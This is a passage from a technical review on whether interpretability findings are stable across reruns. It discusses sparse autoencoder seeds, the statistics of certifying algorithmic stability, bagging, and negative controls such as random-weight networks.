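A feature in a crowded region might seem to recur only because some other feature is always close enough to count as a match. This was tested by comparing when matched features were active. The typical correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero. The matches were therefore real, and they were closest in the most crowded regions. This result and the idea that unstable features share a subspace may both be right, despite seeming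 to conflict, because a subspace with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room for features that are far apart.

The classifier was trained and tested only on features that matched in both other runs or in neither, which leaves out the hardest cases. The label is also looser than Gerasimov and colleagues' definition, since a feature that reappears 80% of the time would match in both of two independent runs 64% of the time. But a repeat with five seeds gave slightly better predictions, so the small number of runs probably didn't cause the result.

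Someone still has to train several autoencoders to get the first set of labels. After that, the classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. The score rose to 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to suit that model.

### Matched features can behave differently

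Two features with similar decoder directions add similar things to the reconstruction, but they may be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this with two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution, recorded how the model's output changed, and then did the same with the feature's one-to-one partner from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

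Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, or when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions. In another check, Li kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. All the cosines were still exactly 1, but no pair passed.

Li also gives a formula for the difference between two features' contributions at the layer where the autoencoder sits:

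error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activity across inputs, and r is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. With c = 0.7, the error is at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, even if the features are always active together. This is twice the limit of 0.25. Applying that limit to this formula predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs, so a pair that only just counts as a match at 0.7 will almost certainly behave differently when removed. To satisfy the limit, c × ρ has to be at least about 0.87. Researchers who want to edit a model need a much stricter matching rule than the usual one.

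Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activity. For example, suppose a dictionary contains these four directions:

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (1/2, 1/2, 1/√2), d = (1/2, 1/2, −1/√2)

Both a + b and c + d equal (1, 1, 0). One autoencoder could reconstruct this activation perfectly with features a and b active, while another with the same dictionary could do so with c and d. An analyst who asked which features were present would get a completely different list from each.

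### Making features more stable

Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same values z, apart from the order and sign of the features. They made three changes to a TopK autoencoder to bring it closer to this ideal. First, they allowed negative values, so one feature could represent both a direction and its opposite. Second, they added a penalty that pushes features that are active together towards perpendicular directions, which makes cases like a + b = c + d less likely. Third, they replaced the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

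The table shows the Jaccard index between the features that two runs activate for the same input, after matching.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full method almost solves the problem on artificial data. On real models, it reconstructs the activations better than the standard autoencoder but is less stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different training runs still reach different solutions. The simpler changes help on real data, but the best version depends on the model.

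Gerasimov and colleagues took an approach closer to stability selection. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities, and briefly trained a new autoencoder that started from them. It did about as well as an ordinary one at reconstructing activations and on standard tests. During the extra training, some features drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

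Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed a third approach, archetypal autoencoders, in which every decoder direction is a mixture of typical data points found by k-means. They reported more stable dictionaries, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out that all the runs started from the same k-means centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move closer together, and only stabilisation shows that the data determine the result.

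When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal runs different random starts, the distance between the runs' dictionaries (one minus the cosine, averaged over nearest neighbours) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK autoencoders it fell to 0.17. Ordinary autoencoders given the shared k-means start became more stable than the archetypal ones, so the stability in these experiments came from the starting point. The tests covered one layer of a small language model and one class of images, so the archetypal method might still help elsewhere.

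They also found a problem with the cosine measure. If activations lie far from zero, directions near the average activation all point roughly the same way. Subtracting the average activation reduced the average cosine among the k-means centres for Pythia-160M from 0.36 to almost zero. A study that skips this step can report agreement that has nothing to do with the features.

### Should researchers aim for consistency?

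Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should prioritize consistency across seeds and report it routinely. Otherwise, researchers have to label the features again after every training run, and a circuit built from one run's features may be impossible to reproduce. They also dispute that autoencoders are bound to be inconsistent. TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M reached 0.80 on their measure, which is the average absolute cosine between decoder directions after one-to-one assignment.

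The average of 0.80 is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it can include many features below 0.7 and ignores the encoder. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

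The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Features that are rarely or never active may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' L1 autoencoder had many such features, which lowered its average consistency. Other studies exclude them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, excludes such features when their encoder and decoder hardly match.

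Song and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that even if autoencoders are only a pragmatic way of dividing up activity, the parts are more useful if they are stable. Some researchers worry that demanding consistency would stifle exploration. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploring, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. Others would rather study circuits and broader concepts than individual features, to which Song and colleagues reply that circuits built on shifting features are hard to trust. This last reply is weaker if the subspaces are stable, because a researcher could build on those instead.

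One of their own experiments also complicates the case for consistency. They gave an autoencoder 160 features to learn data built from 80 true ones. The learned features closely matched the true ones, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. With spare capacity, several learned features can closely match the same true one, and different runs can settle on different versions. Taken with the archetypal case, where agreement was high, this result shows that agreement between runs doesn't prove whether a dictionary is good or bad.

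How much consistency matters depends on what the autoencoder is for. An engineer who uses one autoencoder to monitor one model needs its features to work, and it matters little whether another training run would find them. A scientist who claims that a model represents a certain concept with a certain feature needs to show that the feature, or the same subspace, recurs across runs. Ghosh and colleagues similarly advise that small training runs are often enough for reconstruction, but that researchers should check reproducibility explicitly when they treat individual features as scientific objects.

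## The cost of reruns and what they can certify

Gerasimov and colleagues could train 96 sparse autoencoders because each one was small and the language model underneath never changed. Training 96 copies of a large language model would be a different matter. The cost of a stability analysis is

total cost = number of reruns × cost of one rerun

and most of the difference between an easy case and an impossible one comes from the cost of one rerun.

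### How many reruns, and what each one costs

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, worked out how many trials one kind of stability test needs. They start from an explanation that marks the most important parts of an input, such as a few patches of an image. They then reveal a few more parts at random, many times, and count how often the model's prediction stays the same. To estimate this share to within a margin t, with a probability of at least 1 − a, they need

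N ≥ ln(2/a) / (2t²)

trials. With t = a = 0.1, that is 150. The formula holds for any share of independent yes-or-no trials, so an analyst can also use it for a selection frequency over random subsamples of one data set. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number to 600. Getting the frequencies of 1,000 features within 0.1 all at once takes 496, because the number of features only enters through a logarithm. The size of the model doesn't enter at all.

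It does affect how much computation each rerun takes. Suppose a language model has 10 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. An analyst might explain 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, using 100 variations of every prompt, or might train a sparse autoencoder with a billion weights on activations from eight billion tokens, the number Paulo and Belrose used.

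| What the analyst repeats | Operations for one rerun | Cost of 100 reruns, as a share of training the model once |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining new inputs to the same model | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.02% |
| Refitting the interpretation tool | 2 × 10²⁰ | 17% |
| Retraining the model | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10,000% |

Only retraining the language model itself is too expensive to repeat. Refitting the autoencoder 100 times is also expensive, but a developer that could afford to train the language model could afford it. If the reruns differ only in the autoencoder's random seed, the analyst can run the language model once and train all 100 autoencoders on the same activations, which cuts the cost to about 4% of what it would otherwise be. Small models, such as the Lasso or a random forest, can be fully retrained in seconds or minutes.

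The main burden of a rerun is sometimes human labor rather than computation. Rewolinski and Yu's comparison of cleaned medical records depended on the work of 19 students. AI agents that write and run analysis code could greatly reduce this labor. But agents built on the same language model may make similar choices, so agreement among 19 of them would probably be weaker evidence than agreement among 19 people.

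### Public collections of repeated training runs

Researchers who can't afford to retrain a language model can use models that others have retrained. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 BERT models that differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. Most published findings about BERT had rested on a few released models, so it was unclear whether they applied to BERT's training procedure in general or only to those particular models. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, and all 25 took about 43,000 chip-hours.

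Sellam and colleagues also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to analyse such a collection. The analyst draws 25 models from the 25 with repeats allowed, draws a new set of test examples in the same way, and computes the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on the seeds and the examples. They designed the method for scores such as accuracy, and their proof covers only measures that average over examples. A researcher could still borrow the idea and record whether a given finding appears in each model.

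*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a newer collection of models that generate text. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 snapshots from each run. The team stopped at 410 million because they had limited computing power and preferred more seeds to larger models. They mention a group that trained ten models with 7 billion weights, but those models aren't public.

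Average accuracy was similar across seeds at most sizes, but individual answers varied more. On two sets of science questions, chance-corrected agreement between a run and the reference run ended at only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size went wrong during training and ended with unusually low accuracy. If a circuit were missing from those two, the failed training would be the likely reason, and Yu and Kumbier's screening step would remove both runs before any test of stability.

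Ten runs also give a rough estimate of how often a finding recurs. A finding that appears in all ten could still have a true frequency as low as 0.74, at 95% confidence. If it appears in all of 25 runs, the lower limit is 0.89.

### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Many models go through general pre-training and then a shorter stage of fine-tuning for one task. An analyst can repeat the fine-tuning without repeating the pre-training. Sellam and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments took about 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours for each BERT model, including five repeats and a search over settings. But rerunning only the fine-tuning can't show whether a finding depends on the pre-training.

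Researchers could also study small models and hope that large ones behave similarly. Van der Wal and colleagues found some support for this. They measured how well a simple classifier could extract information about grammar and meaning from a model's activations during training, and the curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. But these are averages over whole tasks, and a particular feature or circuit could be stable in a small model and unstable in a large one. Stopping runs early saves little compute, because they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict which runs would end badly.

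For some procedures, mathematics can replace refitting. In ridge regression, a single fit gives the error that every leave-one-out model would make on the record it didn't see:

error without record i = (error with record i) / (1 − hᵢ)

where hᵢ measures how strongly the record pulls its own prediction. If the error is 0.3 and hᵢ is 0.4, the error without that record is 0.5. For more complicated models, influence functions use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would shift without one record. They assume that the new solution lies close to the old one. Retraining a neural network can lead somewhere else entirely, and the approximation can't detect this.

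Lim and colleagues predicted the stability of a sparse autoencoder's features from a single run. This also saves reruns, but someone must first train several autoencoders to learn how to make the prediction.

### What a limited number of fits can certify

Suppose an analyst can afford some reruns and wants a guarantee that the procedure is stable. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked when this is possible. They define an algorithm as (ε, δ)-stable at sample size n if

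P(|f̂ₙ(x) − f̂ₙ₋₁(x)| > ε) ≤ δ

Here f̂ₙ is the model fitted to n records, f̂ₙ₋₁ is the model fitted after removing one of them, and x is a new case. The probability that removing the record changes the prediction for x by more than ε must be at most δ.

In a black-box test, the analyst can run the algorithm on any data, including resampled or invented records, and can choose each data set based on earlier results, but can't inspect the code. Kim and Barber also require the test to be valid without assumptions, meaning that its chance of certifying an unstable algorithm must be at most α for any algorithm and any source of data. The test's power is its chance of certifying a stable algorithm.

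In a simple stability test, the analyst divides the data into k separate sets of n records. For each set, the analyst fits the algorithm with and without one record and compares the two predictions for a new case. The analyst certifies the algorithm as stable if few enough of the k predictions change by more than ε.

With δ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and k = 10, an algorithm that is unstable slightly more than 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of showing no changes in ten comparisons, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Certifying every algorithm that shows no changes would therefore break the 5% limit, so the analyst can certify only about one in seven of them, chosen at random. A perfectly stable algorithm never shows changes, so its chance of a certificate is about one in seven, or 14%.

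Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, proved that cleverer tests can't escape this problem:

power ≤ α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(B/n)

B is the total number of training records the analyst feeds to the algorithm over all runs, so B/n is the number of full-size fits. δ* is the true probability that removing a record changes the prediction by more than ε.

For a perfectly stable algorithm, δ* = 0. To reach a power of 0.8 with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the analyst needs

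B/n ≥ ln(0.8/0.05) / ln(1/0.9) = 26.3

or at least 27 full fits. With δ = 0.01, the minimum is 276. It also rises if the algorithm is less than perfect. With δ = 0.1 and δ* = 0.05, it is 52. The simple test needs about twice as many fits as comparisons, because each comparison involves two models. For a model as expensive as BERT, 27 fits would take about 47,000 chip-hours and 276 would take about 477,000.

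### Why more reruns can't replace more data

Kim and Barber found a further limit that no amount of computing removes. If the features and outcomes are real numbers and the analyst has N labelled records, the power is at most about

α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(N/n)

however often the analyst runs the algorithm. With one data set's worth of records, N = n, and the limit for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 is 0.05/0.9 = 0.056. A test that ignored the data and issued certificates at random 5% of the time would do almost as well.

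The proof takes a stable algorithm and alters it so that it becomes unstable whenever the data contain one exact value, such as an outcome of 3.7182818. It also changes the source of the data so that this value appears in slightly more than 10% of data sets, which makes the altered algorithm unstable. Because there are infinitely many real numbers, the analyst's invented data will almost certainly never include the value. Unless the value is in the real data, which has a chance of only about 10%, every test gives the same result for both algorithms. The analyst may certify the altered algorithm at most 5% of the time, and so can hardly ever certify the original.

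Stability is easier to certify at a sample size smaller than the full dataset. An analyst with 27,000 records can split them into 27 separate sets of 1,000 and have an 86% chance of certifying an algorithm that is perfectly stable at that size. The result doesn't guarantee stability for the model fitted to all 27,000 records, which is usually the one that matters.

Luo and Barber showed that the limit can disappear when the data have few possible values, because the analyst can then try them all. This is rarely practical, since even 40 yes-or-no features allow more than a trillion different records. Unlabelled records can also help if the outcome is yes or no, because the analyst can try both labels.

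It is more useful to know how the algorithm works. Mathematicians have proved that ridge regression and nearest-neighbour methods are stable, so nobody has to test them as black boxes. Knowing only that the fitted model is simple helps very little. Kim and Barber found that testing for stability is almost as hard when the algorithm always returns a linear model, or even a constant, because the steps that produce the model can still be arbitrarily complicated. An interpretable model can therefore come from a procedure whose stability nobody can certify.

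### What the limits mean for interpretations

These theorems concern how removing one record changes a prediction, while a stability analysis usually compares findings across half-samples or seeds. But part of the argument seems to carry over. We can write a finding as a number, such as 1 if feature A is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The procedure then returns a constant, and with ε = 0.5, stability means that removing a record rarely changes whether A appears. Restricting the algorithm to constants hardly makes certification easier, so an analyst with a single data set can't expect to certify this kind of stability without assumptions either.

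More reruns can still show, as precisely as the analyst likes, how often A appears across random half-samples of these particular records. They can't certify how the procedure would behave on new data sets. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on false discoveries does apply beyond the data at hand, but it depends on assumptions about the records and the selector.

Seeds are an easier case, because a computer can supply as many new ones as the analyst wants, and the only limit is the compute needed for retraining. If a finding survives 29 retrainings on the same data with new seeds, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that it would fail in less than 10% of further retrainings. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 retrainings without a failure.

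### Making a procedure stable by averaging

If we can't certify that a procedure is stable, we can try to make it stable. Bagging, which Breiman proposed in 1996, runs an algorithm on many random subsamples or bootstrap samples and averages the outputs. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that this works for any algorithm whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and for every data set. With subsamples of m records out of n, and p = m/n, the average is (ε, δ)-stable if

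δε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p))

In this version, δ is the share of records whose removal may change the average by more than ε.

This applies to stability analysis because A's selection frequency is an average of this kind. Each rerun returns 1 if it selects A and 0 if it doesn't. With 1,000 records, half-samples and δ = 0.1, the formula gives ε = 0.05. So for at least 90% of the records, removing any one of them changes A's selection frequency by at most 0.05, even if the underlying selector is very unstable.

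The proof works because many records can't all have a large influence. Removing a record matters only if subsamples with that record tend to give different outputs from subsamples without it. But outputs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and the influences of all n records have to share that variance.

A single record can still have a large effect. Suppose a procedure selects A exactly when record 17 is in the subsample. With half-samples, A's selection frequency is 0.5, and removing record 17 reduces it to zero. Soloff and colleagues showed that no guarantee for the most influential record can limit the change to less than this. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, extended the average guarantee to changes of several records.

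The formula also assumes an unlimited number of subsamples. A finite number adds noise, and Soloff and colleagues' theorem requires (2/ε²) × ln(4/δ) reruns to keep both ε and δ within twice their ideal values. In the example, that is about 2,950 reruns for a guarantee of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. They call the number needed to match the ideal case "typically unrealistic in practice". Thousands of reruns are feasible for the Lasso but not for training language models.

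Smaller subsamples take less compute to fit and give a stronger guarantee. With 100 of the 1,000 records in each, ε falls from 0.05 to 0.017. But each fit then uses only a tenth of the data, so it is more likely to miss weak effects, which is partly why the frequencies are more stable.

*Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) extends the theory to other changes in the data. The averaging has to add enough variation of the right kind to hide the change. For example, to protect a result against missing values, the analyst averages over versions of the data with more values missing. In the simplest case, making about λ times as many values missing limits the average squared change in the output to 1/λ. If 1% of values are usually missing, the analyst must average over data with about 20% missing to limit the average squared change to 0.05. Barber and Samworth leave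 open whether the theory can give useful guarantees for the choice of settings or starting point.

Averaging also requires knowing which outputs correspond across runs. A circuit's edges have fixed names, so their frequencies can be averaged directly. Features from different autoencoders have to be matched first, and a poor matching rule would make their average meaningless.

### From stable averages back to findings

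Stable frequencies don't guarantee a stable list. If A has a selection frequency of 0.701 and the threshold is 0.7, removing one record can still drop A from the list. Similarly, if an analyst reports only the most frequent result and two results are nearly tied, removing one record can change which one is reported.

Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, let the analyst report more than one model when the evidence is close. Their method counts how often each complete model appears across the subsamples, then keeps every model that would lead by a clear margin after a small change to these frequencies. For example, it can return both tied models when the frequencies are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, but only the leader when they are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) applies a similar method to the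 top k items of a ranking, adding extra items when the order is close.

Adrian and colleagues count a result as stable if the models returned with and without a record have at least one in common. They guarantee that this fails for at most a share δ of the records, where

δ = (1/ε²) × (1 − 1/M) × (p / ((n − 1)(1 − p)) + 16e²/R)

M is the number of candidate models, R is the number of reruns, e is about 2.718, and ε now controls how readily the method returns extra models. With 1,000 records and half-samples, the first term in the last bracket is about 0.001. The second term takes about 118,000 reruns to get that small.

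They tested the method on measurements of 11 signalling proteins in 759 cells. To find which proteins are directly related, they fitted a graph to each of 10,000 subsamples of 700 cells.

| Method | Share of removals that left no graph in common | Average number of graphs returned |
|---|---|---|
| One fit on all the data | 0.453 | 1 |
| Most frequent graph | 0.112 | 1 |
| Connections in at least half the reruns | 0.013 | 1 |
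| Two most frequent graphs | 0.008 | 2 |
| Inflated argmax | 0.008 | 1.58 |

The two most frequent graphs appeared in only 9.3% and 8.5% of the reruns and differed by a single connection. A biologist who sees both knows which connection to investigate next. But stability selection, which counts connections and returns one graph, almost matched the new method, so most of the improvement came from the counting. The theorem's guarantee played no part in this result. Adrian and colleagues used ε = 0.02, for which the formula gives a δ of about 69. Since δ is a limit on a share, a value above 1 rules nothing out. More reruns wouldn't have helped, because with such a small ε and such large subsamples, even an unlimited number would leave δ at about 39. The low instability they measured is good evidence about this data set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

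## Whether a stable interpretation is a true one

The remaining premise is that agreement between reruns is evidence for a finding. This is hard to test because the right answer is rarely known. In the broadest attempt so far, Gan and colleagues measured the stability of popular methods on public benchmark data. For clustering, they could also compare the results with known groups.

### How stable popular methods are

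| Task | Methods include | Main measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking features by importance | Lasso, ridge, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, gradient boosting, several explanations of a small neural network, permutation importance, Shapley values (which SHAP estimates) | Average overlap of the top ten features |
| Clustering | K-means, hierarchical, spectral and mixture-model clustering | Adjusted Rand index |
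| Dimension reduction | Principal component analysis, t-SNE, UMAP, deep autoencoders | Agreement of clusters, and of nearest neighbours, in the reduced data |

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings pair by pair. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance.

Gan and colleagues ran each feature-importance method 100 times, each time training on a random 70% of the records and testing the predictions on the rest. For clustering and dimension reduction, they ran each method 50 times, either on a random 70% of the records or on data with added noise. They give the number of data sets as 25 in the main text and 33 in the appendix. The data sets range from 71 records to more than 50,000.

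Importance rankings were often unstable. The most extreme case was a DNase sequencing dataset with more features than records. There, permutation importance applied to a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, and every other method scored below 0.3. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty scored 0.22 on these data but 0.81 on PANCAN, a dataset of gene measurements from five types of tumour that also has more features than records. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method's published stability score applies to new data.

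Random forests, and permutation importance applied to them, were the most stable on average, though no method was the most stable on every data set. Shapley values and explanations of the neural network were the least stable. Gan and colleagues trained the network for only two passes over the data in classification and ten in regression, which may explain some of its instability.

The score above 0.9 on the DNase data may also result from how the software breaks ties. Permutation importance shuffles one feature at a time, and a forest with thousands of features may lose no accuracy when a single feature is shuffled. Most features would then tie at zero, and software that breaks ties by column order would return nearly the same top ten every time, whatever the data. Counting the ties would be an easy way to check this explanation.

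Average overlap also isn't corrected for chance. Two random rankings of p features share d/p of their top d on average, so the expected average overlap for the top ten is 5.5/p. That is 0.34 for a dried-bean data set with 16 features and almost zero for PANCAN, which has 13,244. A score of 0.3 would therefore be far better than chance on PANCAN but no better on the bean data.

Different methods often produced different importance rankings from the same data, even when their predictions mostly matched. A linear support vector machine and ridge logistic regression predicted the same label for 91.7% of test records on average, but their importance rankings had an average overlap of 0.34. For most pairs of classification methods, the overlap was between 0.2 and 0.3.

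Gan and colleagues tested whether more accurate models had more stable interpretations by fitting a line for each data set, across all methods, and a line for each method, across all data sets. The slope was significant for only two classification data sets and two regression data sets, and for none of the methods. This is weak evidence that accuracy and stability are unrelated, because each method's line rests on about 13 data sets and the correction for multiple tests is severe. With 13 tests, it turns any p-value above 0.077 into 1. All the lines for regression also seemed to slope upwards, so accuracy may help somewhat. But stability doesn't require accuracy, since on one set of wine data the accuracy score was only about 0.5 while most methods had a stability of about 0.9.

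Clusterings were more stable than importance rankings, but some of the stable ones were wrong. On records of 236 bees from nine species, single-linkage clustering had a stability of 0.993, yet its agreement with the true species was only 0.472. On breast cancer data from the TCGA project, Gan and colleagues reduced 353 features to two dimensions and then clustered the patients. The clusters recurred moderately well, but for every reduction method their agreement with the five known classes was zero, no better than chance. The patients might form real groups that cut across those classes. But an analyst who took the recurring clusters for the five classes would have been wrong. (It's unclear why these data were in the comparison at all, since Gan and colleagues had set out to exclude data sets whose accuracy was always below 0.2.)

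The study's most important limit is that it covers only tables of data, not images, text or written rules, so we can't use it to judge how stable circuits or heat maps are. Gan and colleagues also gave the clustering algorithms the correct number of clusters, which analysts of new data don't have. Any two random 70% samples share about 70% of their records, so fresh data would probably produce less agreement than the study found.

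### How a stable finding can be wrong

A model that fits badly can be as stable as a program that always prints the same features, but it is harder to spot. Suppose an outcome is

y = x₁² + 0.3x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. About 96% of the variation in y comes from x₁. But y is large when x₁ is far from zero in either direction, so the linear correlation between them is zero. The correlation between x₂ and y is about 0.21. An analyst with 10,000 records who reports the feature with the strongest linear correlation will name x₂ in practically every half-sample.

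A random forest can fit the curve, so it would rank x₁ first in every rerun. Both procedures are stable, but they rank different features first. Rerunning them won't show which ranking is right, but comparing their predictions will, because a straight line in x₂ explains only about 4% of the variation and the forest explains nearly all of it.

An analyst might instead check whether several methods agree. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that any claim of stable explanations should either be checked this way or be limited to one method. They compared three chest X-ray classifiers, all with an AUROC above 0.99, using heat-map methods. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an average Jaccard index of 0.777. With Grad-CAM++, its score was 17.3% lower, and DenseNet201 had the most stable maps. Agreement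 between methods is useful, but it doesn't prove an interpretation true either. In the example above, the Lasso and ridge regression would both favour x₂, because both fit straight lines.

Stability across similar inputs has the same weakness. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that stable SHAP values can still mislead if the model isn't additive, meaning one feature's effect depends on another. If a model multiplies x₁ by x₂, raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is positive and reduces it when x₂ is negative. A plot of SHAP values against x₁ alone can easily hide this dependence on x₂.

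Several circuits may explain a network's behavior equally well, and a search can keep returning the same one, so it helps to run a different experiment on the network instead of repeating the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the output when the other is switched off. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help choose between them, because each contains one component.

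Suppose the researcher then forces A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. We know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates in this example, but we usually don't in a large network.

### Testing the method where there is nothing to find

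A negative control runs the same procedure on material that should not contain the finding. Analysts working with tables can shuffle the data, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann did with the vitamin genes. For a neural network, a natural control is a copy with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. The researcher picks a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a classifier that reads a concept from the network's activity. The researcher then calculates the score for the trained network and for B random copies:

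p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none does as well as the trained network, and the copies need no training. Like any test at the 5% level, this one will still pass an untrained network about one time in 20.

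The paper applies the test to 1,000 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier using any layer of the trained BERT predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing would. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than the same classifier did on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" presumably reveal much of the sentiment.

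Resampling the sentences would probably not have exposed this problem. The random network preserves the same information about the same words in every subsample, so the classifier would keep beating chance. The result is stable, and the activity does contain information about sentiment, but it doesn't follow that BERT learned to work out the sentiment.

Some findings survive the control. When the classifier predicted parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than their random copies. In another experiment, a model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160M. The control kept the learned representations of individual words and randomised the rest of the network. Those word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The final layers of the trained network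 did clearly better than the final random layers, so training had added some knowledge of geography.

Different controls rule out different explanations. Shuffling the sentiment labels would have tested only whether BERT's activity is related to sentiment, and the trained network would have passed. Randomising the weights tests whether that relationship depends on training.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well a language model could use it to recognise where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about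 as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only under a harsher control that replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

The features did differ. In trained networks, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. "Active on the word 'river'" can be an accurate description of a feature in a random network, and it is easy to check. The high scores were therefore correct, but they don't show that the network learned anything.

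Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. Another let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

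The autoencoder with fixed random directions would fail a stability analysis that used new seeds, because its directions would differ between runs. But if every run used the same random directions, they would match perfectly and still be meaningless.

Biologists have used a similar control on gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity predicts how a disease will develop. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet et al., 2011) compared 47 published signatures with random sets of genes, using 1,000 sets of the same size for each signature. The paper confirmed that 42 of the 47 were associated with patients' survival. But 11 did worse than the typical random set, and only 18 beat at least 95% of the random sets.

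A likely reason is that the activity of many genes rises and falls together in tumours, so almost any large set picks up some of the same signal. The association between a random set and survival is therefore real and would probably recur in most subsamples of the patients, but it doesn't support the claim that the genes in that set drive the disease.

### When a true finding doesn't recur

Allen and colleagues call stability necessary for a reliable finding, but whether it is depends on what counts as the finding. Studies of breast cancer have produced many gene signatures with very few genes in common. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* argues that several of these signatures point to the same biological pathways (groups of genes that work together). *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature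 stability* (Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2010) reports that signatures based on the activity of whole sets of genes were more stable than those based on single genes.

If a pathway matters but each study picks different genes from it, an analyst who checks whether the same genes recur will reject a true finding. The same thing happens with near-copies of a feature and with autoencoder features that change between runs while their subspace stays much the same. Stability is still necessary in these cases, but only at the level of the group.

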